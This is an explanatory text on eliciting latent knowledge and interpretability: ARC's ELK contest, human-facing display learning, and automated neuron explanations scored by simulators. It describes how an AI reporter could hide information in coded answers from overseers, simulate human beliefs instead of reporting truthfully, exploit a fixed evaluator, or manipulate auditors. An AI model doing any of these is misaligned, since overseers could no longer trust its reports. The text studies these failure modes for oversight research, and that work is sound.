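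Turner concluded that his design defeats the plain human simulator in an interesting way but fails in the worst case, and that a better design would have to rule out every use of the human net except honest translation. He thought there was a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample. Neither he nor ARC estimated how likely gradient descent is to find the imaginary cameras, so we can't tell from the argument how often the scheme would fail in practice.

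ARC's later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a strategy that needs no translation into human terms. The strategy is to use examples with no tampering to find the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, then check whether that reason still applies in a new case. ARC admits that this outline hides a lot of complexity.

### Answers that another network has to use

In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter. Winning proposals had to survive every counterexample published so far, so a prize meant only that ARC needed a new assumption to break the proposal. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. With 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, the total came to $274,000.

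The largest group of winners, 16 individuals or teams, rewarded the reporter for giving answers that helped another AI, the auxiliary model, with some task. The task was most often to guess the predictor's activations. Other entrants had the auxiliary model predict future footage, or attack or defend the sensors.

Rewarding a reporter for answers that are useful to the auxiliary improves on the simpler idea of rewarding it for varied answers. Rewarding variety is meant to count against a human simulator, which cannot tell apart two worlds that look alike on camera, but a reporter can vary its answers without being honest. It can treat the predictor's state as a random number, use that number to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible, and answer as if that world were real. Such answers would be hard to use if the auxiliary has limited computing power, so a reward for usefulness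 might favour the direct translator.

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, one of the winning teams, proposed a design in which the reporter sees the observations, and the part that predicts the rest of the video can learn about them only by asking the reporter questions. A human simulator leaves out whatever a person would have missed, while a direct translator passes on everything that can be expressed in human terms. The direct translator should therefore lead to better predictions if some training videos take superhuman understanding to predict.

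In Turner's design, the predictor can ignore the human net and lose only some thinking time. Here the answers are the only source of information. This makes honest answers more valuable, but it also makes the design more likely to reduce performance, since human terms may be too coarse for some predictions. The team thought the loss might be small if a high-level summary is enough. Unlike in Turner's design, training also adapts the part that reads the answers, so that part can learn to send the question "What was the input?", get the footage back and make the prediction using its own concepts. The team proposed penalties for long answers, for unpredictable ones, and for questions and answers that do not resemble human ones.

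### Meaning by convention

An answer can be useful without meaning what it seems to mean, because the reporter and the auxiliary can develop a code. For example, "the diamond is safe" might stand for one state of the predictor and "yes, the diamond is still there" for another. ARC calls this steganography, the hiding of one message inside another.

The reporter could also encode information in its answers to questions that labellers can't answer. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "no" 90% of the time, independently of the others. Honest answers to all 20 carry about 9.4 bits of information. If the reporter chooses its answers without regard to the truth, they can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million states, once the auxiliary has learned the convention. Labellers can't mark any of these answers wrong, so the reward for usefulness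 favours the code over honest answers. ARC thinks channels like these are essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that fail because of them.

Entrants tried to block hidden messages by removing differences in wording, allowing only a few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. To hide a message, a reporter then has to construct a whole fictional world that both fits the footage and encodes the message. This could be hard to compute, but ARC describes cases where it would not be. For instance, events on the dark side of the moon don't affect the other answers, so the reporter can vary its answers about them freely to encode the message.

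Developers can't leave out questions about tampering the way they can leave out questions about the moon. If tampering is possible, the footage doesn't establish what happened in the vault or whether anyone interfered with the camera. The answer to the overseer's most important question can then become another symbol in the code. ARC considered it substantially more pessimistic to assume that this could happen, and gave prizes to proposals that could be broken only in this way.

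*ELK Sub—Note-taking in internal rollouts* develops one of the entries, in which an AI periodically has to turn its internal state into notes and continue from them. Its author agrees that information hidden in the notes is the biggest flaw and suggests two defences. The first is to have a separate model paraphrase each note, keeping its meaning but changing its form. The second is to swap notes during training between AIs that started from different settings and data. Each AI would probably have its own arbitrary code, which would look like nonsense to the others, but they would still understand the ordinary meaning. The author expects the codes to converge eventually but to carry much less information.

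Making the reporter useful to a person would avoid a private code that only the auxiliary knows, but ARC points out that it rewards a human simulator over a truthful reporter. In the earlier example of the frozen camera, a guard who is truthfully told that the diamond has gone will expect an empty pedestal on the screen and predict the footage wrongly, while a guard who is told that the diamond is there will predict it correctly. A human simulator's answers help the person make predictions because they describe a world that works as the person expects. Turner's human net could have the same problem whenever it lacks the concepts to reconcile the truth with the footage.

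### Training a describer against a fixed reader

The operators of the coding model could run into these problems even without Turner's architecture. Suppose they freeze a simulated reader that copies a trained specialist, then train the describer until the reader's labels match the known results of past patches. The describer might learn that putting concept 14 first makes this reader answer "broken", and put it first whenever it detects a bad patch, whether or not the network represents concept 14. The labels would be accurate on known cases, but the descriptions would no longer match what was in the network. Unlike the auxiliary, the frozen reader can't learn a code, but the describer can still find one by trial and error because the reader always reacts the same way to the same input.

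The reward in such a set-up depends only on how the reader reacts. Any other input that gets an equally good reaction earns the same reward as an honest description, and nothing guarantees that the honest description is the easiest for the describer to learn. The operators should therefore give the describer a separate objective that tests its descriptions against the network itself, and use the simulated reader only to label the results.

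They can also show the descriptions to people, or to a second simulated reader trained on other specialists' labels. If the describer has been exploiting a quirk of the first reader, the new readers will probably react differently to concept 14. The claim about the imaginary cameras would pass this test, because anyone who reasons like a person would believe it.

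## Mind Composed with Machine: learning displays against a model of the user

A describer can exploit a simulated reader that never changes. In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2020), Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a machine's displays against a simulated reader that they kept refitting to real people's decisions, then tested the displays on people. They call the framework Mind Composed with Machine, though it was "Man Composed with Machine" in the first version, from 2019.

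Hilgard and colleagues wanted to help people make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Most decision aids show a prediction, sometimes with an explanation. The researchers object that these aids reduce people to auditors of the machine and cannot adjust to the systematic mistakes people make when they use predictions.

### A person in place of the last layer

In a neural network classifier, the early layers, φ, turn the input x into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and a simple final part turns z into a prediction. Hilgard and colleagues replaced the final part with a person. A fixed program draws z as a picture, such as a scatterplot or a face, and the person uses the picture to decide.

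Let h(z) be the person's decision on seeing the picture of z, and let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of deciding a when the right answer is y. Training looks for the network parameters θ that

minimise Σ ℓ(yᵢ, h(φ_θ(xᵢ)))

over the training examples. Here z is the internal state, the picture is the description and the person is the reader. Since the drawing program is fixed, training changes the internal state itself until its picture leads people to good decisions. The picture cannot misreport z, but z may come to contain anything that moves people towards the right answer.

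Gradient descent has to know how a small change in z would change the decision, and nobody can compute that for a person. Hilgard and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, written ĥ, which is a small network that predicts the person's decision from z. Training alternates between people and surrogate:

1. Compute z for a sample of examples, show people the pictures and record their decisions a.
2. Fit the surrogate to those decisions by minimising ℓ(a, ĥ(z)).
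3. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust θ to minimise ℓ(y, ĥ(φ_θ(x))).
4. Show people the new pictures and start again.

The surrogate is trained to reproduce people's decisions, right or wrong, while the embedding is trained for accuracy against the right answers. Because the surrogate reproduces people's mistakes, it helps the embedding learn to avoid pictures that cause them. But training the embedding requires right answers for the examples, which the vault's owners did not have for tampering that no one could detect.

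### Scatterplots that people could learn to read without learning

In the first experiment, each of 1,000 examples was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions. From the right angle, the points formed an X or an O, but from most angles they looked like noise. The embedding set the viewing angle. The surrogate was a small image-recognition network that received the plot as a coarse 6-by-6 grid.

Twelve computer science students labelled plots as X or O in rounds of 15, and the system retrained on their answers after each round. They averaged 68% in the first round of the test phase, when the angle was random, and 91% in the fifth. Three quarters of them reached 100%.

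Nobody told the students which answers were right, and after a full practice phase, their accuracy at the start of the test was only 3 points higher than at the start of practice. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better pictures rather than practice. The chess study had no comparable check. The final figure is probably somewhat too high, though. The program ended as soon as a student got a whole test round right, which someone with a true accuracy of 90% has a 21% chance of doing in any one round, and the average may count those students at 100% from then on.

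People also found the plots hard to read when training began from an angle at which a machine classifier was fully accurate. The plots contained all the information, but not in a form people could use. AlphaZero's concepts posed a similar problem, but grandmasters had to adapt to that machine, whereas this one adapted to the students within five rounds of 15 answers. However, an X is already a human concept, and the system only had to find the angle that showed it.

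Some of the final pictures suited only one reader. A student who thinks of an X as straight lines could lead the system to any angle from which many points in those clouds line up, even if another person might not see an X there.

### Loan decisions with a face

The second experiment used real loans from the online lender Lending Club, about half of them repaid. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the main facts of an application along with a computer-altered photograph of an actor's face. Hilgard and colleagues made sure the workers understood that the face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant. The embedding controlled features such as happiness, apparent trustworthiness and direction of gaze. Training and testing took about 5,000 decisions over six rounds, with new workers in each.

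| Who decided, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers with the loan data only | 57.5% |
| Workers with the loan data and the trained face | 69% |
| Workers with the loan data and a predicted probability | 70% |
| A neural network alone | 73% |

The face worked almost as well as the number, but people didn't match the network's accuracy with either. Hilgard and colleagues had not expected the workers to beat the network, since they were not loan officers. The researchers wanted to know whether an abstract picture could convey advice that people have to think about.

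Faces trained this way could easily come to show only a decision, with a smile for "approve" and a frown for "deny". To prevent this, training also penalised faces from which another network could not reconstruct the application. To test whether this worked, Hilgard and colleagues swapped faces among loans for which the surrogate predicted the same decision. Accuracy fell, so the faces conveyed more than a yes or no. A simple linear model could recover the interest rate from z fairly well (it explained 79% of the variation), but it could recover nothing about the applicant's debt relative to income. Workers could not tell from a face which facts it left out.

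The faces may also have influenced people more than they realised. In the first round, when the faces were arbitrary, workers who saw them did worse than workers who saw no face, so they were following uninformative advice. Workers shown faces said in 83% of cases that they relied on the data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% for workers shown a predicted probability. Yet the trained face raised accuracy by 11.5 points. Even workers who said they relied mainly on the data improved over the rounds, though the trend within each group was not statistically significant. Hilgard and colleagues suggest that these workers may have misreported their method or been influenced without noticing, or that by the later rounds only people who were good with the data still preferred it.

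### Doctors who know something the machine does not

People who only pass on the machine's prediction contribute nothing as readers. The third experiment therefore gave the decision-maker information that the machine lacked, but it used simulated doctors instead of people.

Each imaginary emergency patient has a risk equal to

diabetes (0 or 1) + heart disease (0 or 1) + s

where s, from 0 to 3, measures how long the condition went untreated. Only the doctor knows s. The machine sees the two diseases along with the patient's race and income level, which correlate with s in this invented population. It gives the doctor a risk score and the weight it put on each fact. The doctor then decides whether to add s, depending on the simulated doctor's rule. The decision counts as right if it correctly classifies the patient's risk as above 3 or not.

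| Simulated doctor | Weights trained with a surrogate | Weights trained for the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adds s less often, the more weight race or income has | 100% | 89.4% |
| Same, but knows s only roughly | 95.1% | 89.1% |
| Never adds s | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Always adds s | 100% | 67.4% |

The machine alone scored 89.0% by using race and income as rough substitutes for s, which is sensible if nobody knows s. But when a doctor adds the real s, the same information is counted twice, and accuracy drops to 67.4%. Training with the surrogate removed the weights on race and income for the doctor in the first row, who then added s and got every case right. The best description for a reader with extra knowledge can therefore be worse than others when read alone.

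The scores show that the method works when the surrogate has the right form. Hilgard and colleagues wrote the doctors' rules themselves and gave the surrogate a matching structure, with a switch for whether the doctor uses extra information. They also supplied the true risk during training as a clue to s. Real doctors would not follow a rule that the designers know in advance.

### A surrogate that is right only nearby

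Hilgard and colleagues fitted the surrogate to people's reactions to the pictures in use at the time, rather than trying to predict reactions to every possible picture. They found that accuracy could rise even if the surrogate did not match people well, as long as it showed which way to change the pictures.

Suppose a picture has a single setting, z, and people's accuracy in per cent is 75 − (z − 6)²/2. At the initial setting, z = 2, they score 67%. A surrogate fitted near that point is close to the straight line 67 + 4(z − 2), which correctly implies that z should increase. At z = 4 it predicts 75%, while people score 73%, but this error does no harm because the direction was right. If people then label pictures near z = 4, the refitted line is less steep, and further rounds lead to z = 6, where accuracy peaks at 75%.

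Without refitting, training keeps turning the dial up. At z = 10 the old surrogate predicts 99%, and people are back at 67%.

This is why the loop keeps collecting new decisions from people. Hilgard and colleagues also reused decisions from the previous round in early training, and set a rule to stop changing the embedding once the surrogate's uncertainty had doubled. In all but the first round, training finished without triggering the rule. They leave it to future work to find a consistent way to make the most of each human label.

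The finding is less encouraging for a simulated reader that replaces people. In Mind Composed with Machine, people still made the final decisions, so the surrogate could be wrong about a decision as long as it improved the next picture. A simulated reader's decision is used as the label, so it has to match what the person would say, which is a much higher standard.

The simulated reader would also have to stay accurate as the descriptions change. Suppose the coding model's operators train a simulated reader on specialists' labels for one version's concept lists, then use it on the next version. The new lists may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in new combinations. A high fidelity score on the old lists is no evidence that the reader will handle these correctly, even if nobody has tried to exploit it. If the operators also train the describer against the reader, the descriptions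 will shift towards ones where the reader's mistakes raise the describer's score.

Such mistakes may fool only the simulated reader. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes that researchers compute using machine-vision models affect machines' classifications far more than people's. But these changes also shift people's perception, so showing the descriptions to people would not catch every such mistake.

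The simplest precaution is to have people label a sample of new descriptions whenever the coding model or the describer changes, and to refit the simulated reader if they disagree with it. For loans, Hilgard and colleagues collected people's decisions on 400 examples in the first round and 200 in each later one. Labeling on that scale is affordable with crowd workers who can read a face without training. Specialists would first have to learn the new concepts, so the cost of refitting depends more on how quickly people can be retrained than on how quickly the network can.

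### Assisted Perception: aiming at beliefs instead of decisions

The loan system needs the right decision for every training example, and a different decision would require new training. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, avoid this by trying to give users accurate beliefs, which they can then use for whatever they want to do. Their assistant sees the true observations, works out the state of the world, and chooses what to show the user. It picks the observation õ that minimises

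KL( assistant's beliefs ‖ predicted beliefs of the user after seeing õ )

where KL is the measure of difference from the chess study.

The prediction requires a model of how the user updates beliefs. If Reddy and colleagues don't know the user's biases, they infer them from behaviour. After each attempt at a task, they ask what the user was trying to do, work out how someone who knew the true state would have acted, and search for a pattern of false beliefs that would explain the user's actions. They use this inference to improve the next observation, and refit the model as attempts accumulate.

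They tested the method on 12 people, each of whom did four tasks:

- Recognising handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time. Accuracy averaged 74.2% when the assistant chose the rows and 71.7% when they appeared at random.
- Driving a simulated car with a delayed video feed. The assistant replaced old frames with predictions of the current one, and people stayed on the road much better (p < 0.001).
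- Finding the way through a grid from mentions of nearby objects, some of which were missing from the user's map. The assistant learned that people ignored the missing objects and mentioned others instead. They reached their goals faster (p < 0.01).
- Landing a spacecraft in a video game. The assistant exaggerated the tilt indicator, and people kept the craft more level (p < 0.05).

In the landing game, people always played without help first because the assistant had to learn from those attempts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice, although Reddy and colleagues point out that performance improved sharply when the assistant was introduced. They also acknowledge that they could not measure people's beliefs, so something other than more accurate beliefs may explain the improvement. They could measure simulated users' beliefs directly, and those did become more accurate.

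The tilt indicator exaggerates the spacecraft's tilt so that a user who underestimates tilt arrives at roughly the right angle. The displayed angle is false, and it would mislead a user without that bias. The amount of exaggeration differed from person to person. If a describer corrected for a specialist's biases like this, a simulation of that specialist could label the descriptions correctly while a better-calibrated reader got them wrong.

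If the assistant's beliefs about the world are wrong, the method moves the user towards the same wrong beliefs.

### A model of the evaluator is a means of persuading him

Both systems could mislead people with almost no change to the method. A designer could train the loan system's faces on false answers instead of true ones, or give the assistant in *Assisted Perception* a false belief to convey. Hilgard and colleagues compare this danger to that of persuasive technology in general, and argue that the system's goals should match the user's and that people should know what they reveal about how they think.

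There is direct evidence that this works on people. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained models of how people use AI recommendations and explanations, then altered the explanations to steer people's decisions. Benign alterations significantly improved decisions in most tasks, while adversarial ones increased people's bias against a protected group. People generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

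*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines how an assistant that shares the human's goals perfectly might still keep information from the human for their benefit. The navigation assistant does something similar when it mentions one object and leaves out the others.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a broader case for caution about AI designs that model people. One of its examples, an accurate model of whether humans would approve of described outcomes, is very close to a simulated reader. Its main argument concerns human audits of an AI's work, such as a design for a city's transit system. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, but looking good is weaker evidence if the AI also knows what people look for.

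Auditors' approval can become much weaker evidence that a design is good when the AI has a model of the auditors. In an invented example, 50 of 100 designs are good, and auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They approve 45 good designs and 10 bad ones, so 82% of the approved designs are good. If the model helps the AI get 70% of its bad designs approved, the auditors approve 45 good designs and 35 bad ones, and only 56% of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who prepare by studying past tests, whose scores come to depend less on knowing the subject.

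Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a bug could turn the first into the second. When people reject flawed designs and repair the system that made them, they also select, to some extent, for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than that from a system that optimises against a human model during its own training.

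One reply is that overseers cannot keep knowledge of people out of a capable AI. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) considers withholding such knowledge so that predicting what a person would say is harder for a model than answering honestly. He thinks some of it will reach the model anyway, because human artefacts reveal how people reason, and training a model to answer questions in human terms teaches it how people see the world. He does not want safety to depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from increasingly capable systems, and prefers methods that work even if the AI understands people well. This reply is stronger for language models, which train on human text, than for a system that does only physics.

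In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger 2021), Rohin Shah objects that avoiding human models would also rule out human oversight of how a system thinks, because the system learns about its overseers from their feedback. He expects the task to matter more than the source of the feedback, so he would rather give AI systems work in physics or engineering than in marketing. Garrabrant thinks overseers may learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he has no hope that they could tell whether a system is modelling people to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons. Both agree that a system learns more about people from feedback on its reasoning than from feedback on its results, at least in fields such as physics. Labels on a description of a system's internal state are feedback on its reasoning.

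Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive. They admit that it is hard to see how a system without a model of people would be useful, or how anyone would specify its tasks. They advise modeling people very well or not at all. Operators can take a middle course with simulated readers by adopting the precaution suggested for frozen readers, which is to use the reader only to label finished descriptions. The describer then gets no gradient from a model of its audience, although the operators will still tend to keep describers whose descriptions receive labels they like.

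New auditors, like the new workers in each round of the loan experiment, usually share their predecessors' weaknesses, so a face that misled one group would probably mislead the next. The workers' accuracy was informative because Hilgard and colleagues already knew which borrowers had repaid.

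## Neuron explanations scored by a simulated reader

A neuron is one of the units whose activations make up a neural network's internal state, and researchers can look up how active it was at every word of a text. If a reader uses a claim about what the neuron responds to to predict that activity, comparing the predictions with the recorded activity can show that the claim is wrong. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as the reader. Later work on describing the parts of language models adopted the same procedure.

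### Explain, simulate, score

The network under study was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, as the explainer, received text excerpts where one neuron was highly active, along with that neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 also served as the simulator, which received the explanation and a text without activations and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

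The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p over all tokens t:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means no such relation.

Take a neuron in the coding model, a five-word text and two candidate explanations, all invented:

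| | Tests | failed | before | lunch | today | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Prediction from "failures in software" | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Prediction from "software testing" | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

The real activations average 2 and both sets of predictions average 3. The formula gives 60 / √(48 × 80) for the first explanation and 30 / √(48 × 80) for the second. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, because correlation measures how well the patterns match, regardless of scale.

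A real score pools several excerpts, some on which the neuron was most active and some picked at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a summary for a university course, explain that most neurons are rarely active, so random text alone would contain too few cases to learn from. They also describe a stricter test. Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the network ran, and measured how far its next-word probabilities shifted. They compared this with the shift when they fixed the neuron at its average activation:

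ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations) / (shift with the average activation)

Shifts of 0.01 and 0.04 would give a score of 0.75. The test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

In the chain from internal state to label, the explainer writes the description and the simulator reads it. The simulator's task is to predict the neuron's activations, and nobody trained it to answer as a person would.

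### About one neuron in three hundred

OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the network, and that over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by human contractors.

Bills and colleagues worried that an explanation might help the simulator predict well in a way that people could not follow, so they asked people to compare explanations. People preferred the ones with higher scores, though Atkinson and Feucht report only the direction of this preference, not its size. The preference is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone can prefer an explanation without being able to predict anything from it.

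A low score is ambiguous. The simulator still performed worse than people, so some good explanations may have scored badly. OpenAI notes that other neurons may have no good short explanation, either because they respond to several unrelated things or because they respond to something people have no word for. The latter is ontology mismatch in a single neuron.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in activation space that would be easier to explain than single neurons. They wrote an explanation for a direction, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated. In one layer, the resulting directions had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons. Unlike the training in Mind Composed with Machine, this method changes only which directions researchers examine, not the network itself. An overseer who relied on such directions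 would have descriptions of only those parts of the internal state that the simulator can predict.

### High scores for wrong explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit the explanation, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also collected texts on which the neuron was active and checked whether the explanation covered them. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases the explanations picked out, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

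Among these 300, accuracy in the audit was almost unrelated to the original score (a correlation of −0.1). The error rates are a more serious finding than this, because the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range leaves little room for a correlation.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The excerpts with the highest activations all contain "2000", so the test can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance of this is about 0.05%. EleutherAI, a research group that develops scoring methods that need less compute, describes a similar case, a feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every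 "stop" still gets a high correlation.

Over-broad explanations are particularly dangerous for oversight. If a neuron labelled "failures in software" activates only for failures in Python, operators will see it stay inactive on a broken patch in another language and conclude that the patch works.

Even an explanation that covers the right cases may be wrong about what the neuron does. Huang and colleagues gave the network prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", then replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles the explanations suggest. OpenAI acknowledges this limit with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that a capital letter comes next or count sentences, and its activations on ordinary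 text look the same in both cases.

### A good score without reading

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a rule could score while ignoring the explanation. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most active excerpts first, so Chen's rule predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the others. On 400 neurons it scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which favours it. But the rule works because a pooled correlation can be raised by telling active excerpts from inactive ones, even without finding the right word within an excerpt.

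Most recent work scores features rather than neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In some newer scoring methods, a model only judges whether a passage or some marked words fit the explanation, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates is about 150 times more efficient than simulation. Chen found a similar leak in this kind of scoring. Neuronpedia, a public website of such features, usually cuts its positive examples so that the most active word is in the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle word was marked gave 97.9% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, so the 97.9% figure depends partly on a guess about the version.

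The models may still be using the explanations. In the few stored cases where the middle word pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. Chen also cut natural text at random points, which removes the cue, and gave simulators explanations that belonged to other features. One commercial model's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and an open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both must have been using the explanations.

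This check matters more when the simulator is trained for the task. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's examples, and its score fell by 63% on natural text. The same network trained without explanations reached 83% of the original's score on held-out examples.

### An explainer trained on its best attempts

Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, built specialised versions of both the simulator and the explainer in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They described all 458,752 neurons of the same type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

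Choi and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model as a simulator. Given a neuron's description and a text, it learned to predict the neuron's real activation at every token. They trained it on descriptions taken at random from an explainer's output. They then used this simulator to pick the best description for each of 2,000 new neurons, and trained a second simulator on those descriptions.

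To train the explainer, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring description of each neuron, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce it directly. Descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", four vague or mistaken descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while one that listed the fragments scored 0.86. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the fine-tuned explainer's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons.

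The small Llama explainer scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, and slightly higher than a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini. A co-founder of Transluce later cited the result as evidence that a specialised model can beat a general one, and described the general model as a GPT-4 model probably ten times the size. The published comparison used GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller than GPT-4, so the ratio may be lower.

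Choi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with a human expert on 100 neurons:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Expert's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Not fine-tuned, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The expert was one of the researchers and had scored best of four people in a trial. But the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer tried 25. The simulator was used to pick the best in both cases, so some of the explainer's lead comes from its extra attempts. The average score of 0.151 that Bills and colleagues reported is not comparable with these figures because the network, texts and simulator all differ.

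The automated descriptions are much cheaper than the expert's, at less than five cents per neuron. The expert spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron, which would come to about 27,500 hours for the whole network.

### Text that pleases the scorer

A commenter on a later Transluce post asked whether independent people had evaluated the explainer, since this kind of training tends to produce explanations that sound good to a model but not to humans. The co-founder replied that the explainer is scored on how well its text predicts real activations, not on how the text sounds to a model. He conceded that a language model, the simulator, makes those predictions from the text, so the explainer could raise its score by writing in a way that suits the simulator, and said this was probably happening. He added that the higher-scoring descriptions did look better in his spot checks.

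The reply addresses flattery, because pleasing but false descriptions lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't rule out a private code between the explainer and the simulator. Choi and colleagues trained the simulator on the explainer's descriptions alongside the true activations, then trained the explainer to produce the descriptions that worked best with that simulator. ARC worried about the same set-up in its contest, where a reporter and an auxiliary model could develop new meanings for ordinary sentences. If the explainer habitually wrote "technical terms" for neurons that respond to brackets, the simulator could learn to predict brackets, and the description would score high because the predictions were accurate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may teach the simulator patterns that people cannot interpret.

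Their own figures suggest that any such code was weak. The untuned simulator had never trained on the explainer's descriptions, so it could not have learned a code from them. When it replaced the fine-tuned simulator, scores fell by 0.23 for the automated descriptions and 0.21 for the expert's. If a code had accounted for much of the explainer's success, the automated descriptions should have lost far more than the expert's. This evidence is indirect, though, because both simulators are language models and the expert had also polished the descriptions against the fine-tuned one.

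### People in the simulator's seat

The direct way to test a simulated reader is to give people the same explanations and texts. In *C²R* (2026), three people explained 30 features and predicted when they would be active, and GPT-5-mini did the same. The model and the people agreed on 97.3% of predictions, but the resulting feature scores correlated at only 0.74. These figures are compatible because each person made only 15 predictions per feature (450 in total), so a single disagreement can noticeably change a feature's score. If most of the texts left a feature inactive, two readers would also agree on most predictions by predicting inactivity.

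Other comparisons use ratings. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers judged whether each of 40 explanations was plausible. One agreed with the automated score on 38 and the other on 37. For *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), people and GPT-4o rated the interpretability of 100 features from 1 to 5, and most of their ratings were less than two points apart. Two people picking whole numbers at random would be that close 52% of the time, so this is a weak test of agreement.

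Ratings cannot show whether a reader understood an explanation well enough to apply it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests this more directly. Its explainer, like Choi's, learned from real activations. Three people were given an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, and chose which text activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's explanations and 31.67 with descriptions from Activation Oracles, a more general method of describing activations. In this case, training against activations produced text that people could use. This is the best available answer to the commenter's question, although it rests on only three readers.

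Larger tests are slow and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a crowdsourced test that correlates a neuron's activations with labels for whether the explained concept is present, and notes that using correlation makes the test more expensive. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gave 21 people both the explainer's and the simulator's tasks for an image network. The study included only two neurons and reduced the scale from eleven levels to three to make it manageable, but people still needed 25 minutes on average.

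### True of the neuron, usable by a person

The simulator has been used to test both whether an explanation is true of the neuron's activity and whether a person could use it, but the recorded activations can settle only the first question.

Separating the jobs requires a third set of numbers. Let a be the real activations, p the simulator's predictions, and h the predictions a person makes from the same explanation. The usual score is the correlation of p with a. The correlation of h with a measures how well the person can use the explanation, and the correlation of h with p measures how closely the simulator matches the person. If the explanation of the coding model's neuron were "type K7", a simulator that had learned the code could still score 0.97, while a person would have no idea what to predict.

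A good score and a faithful simulator together do imply something about people. For any three such sets of numbers,

r(h, a) ≥ r(h, p) × r(p, a) − √(1 − r(h, p)²) × √(1 − r(p, a)²)

If an explanation scores 0.97 and the fidelity is 0.9, a person's predictions must correlate with the activations at 0.77 or more. At a score of 0.61, the average for Choi's explainer, the same fidelity guarantees a correlation of only 0.20. The actual correlation may be much higher, but someone has to measure it to find out.

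*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, measures usefulness to people separately, as a gain:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without)

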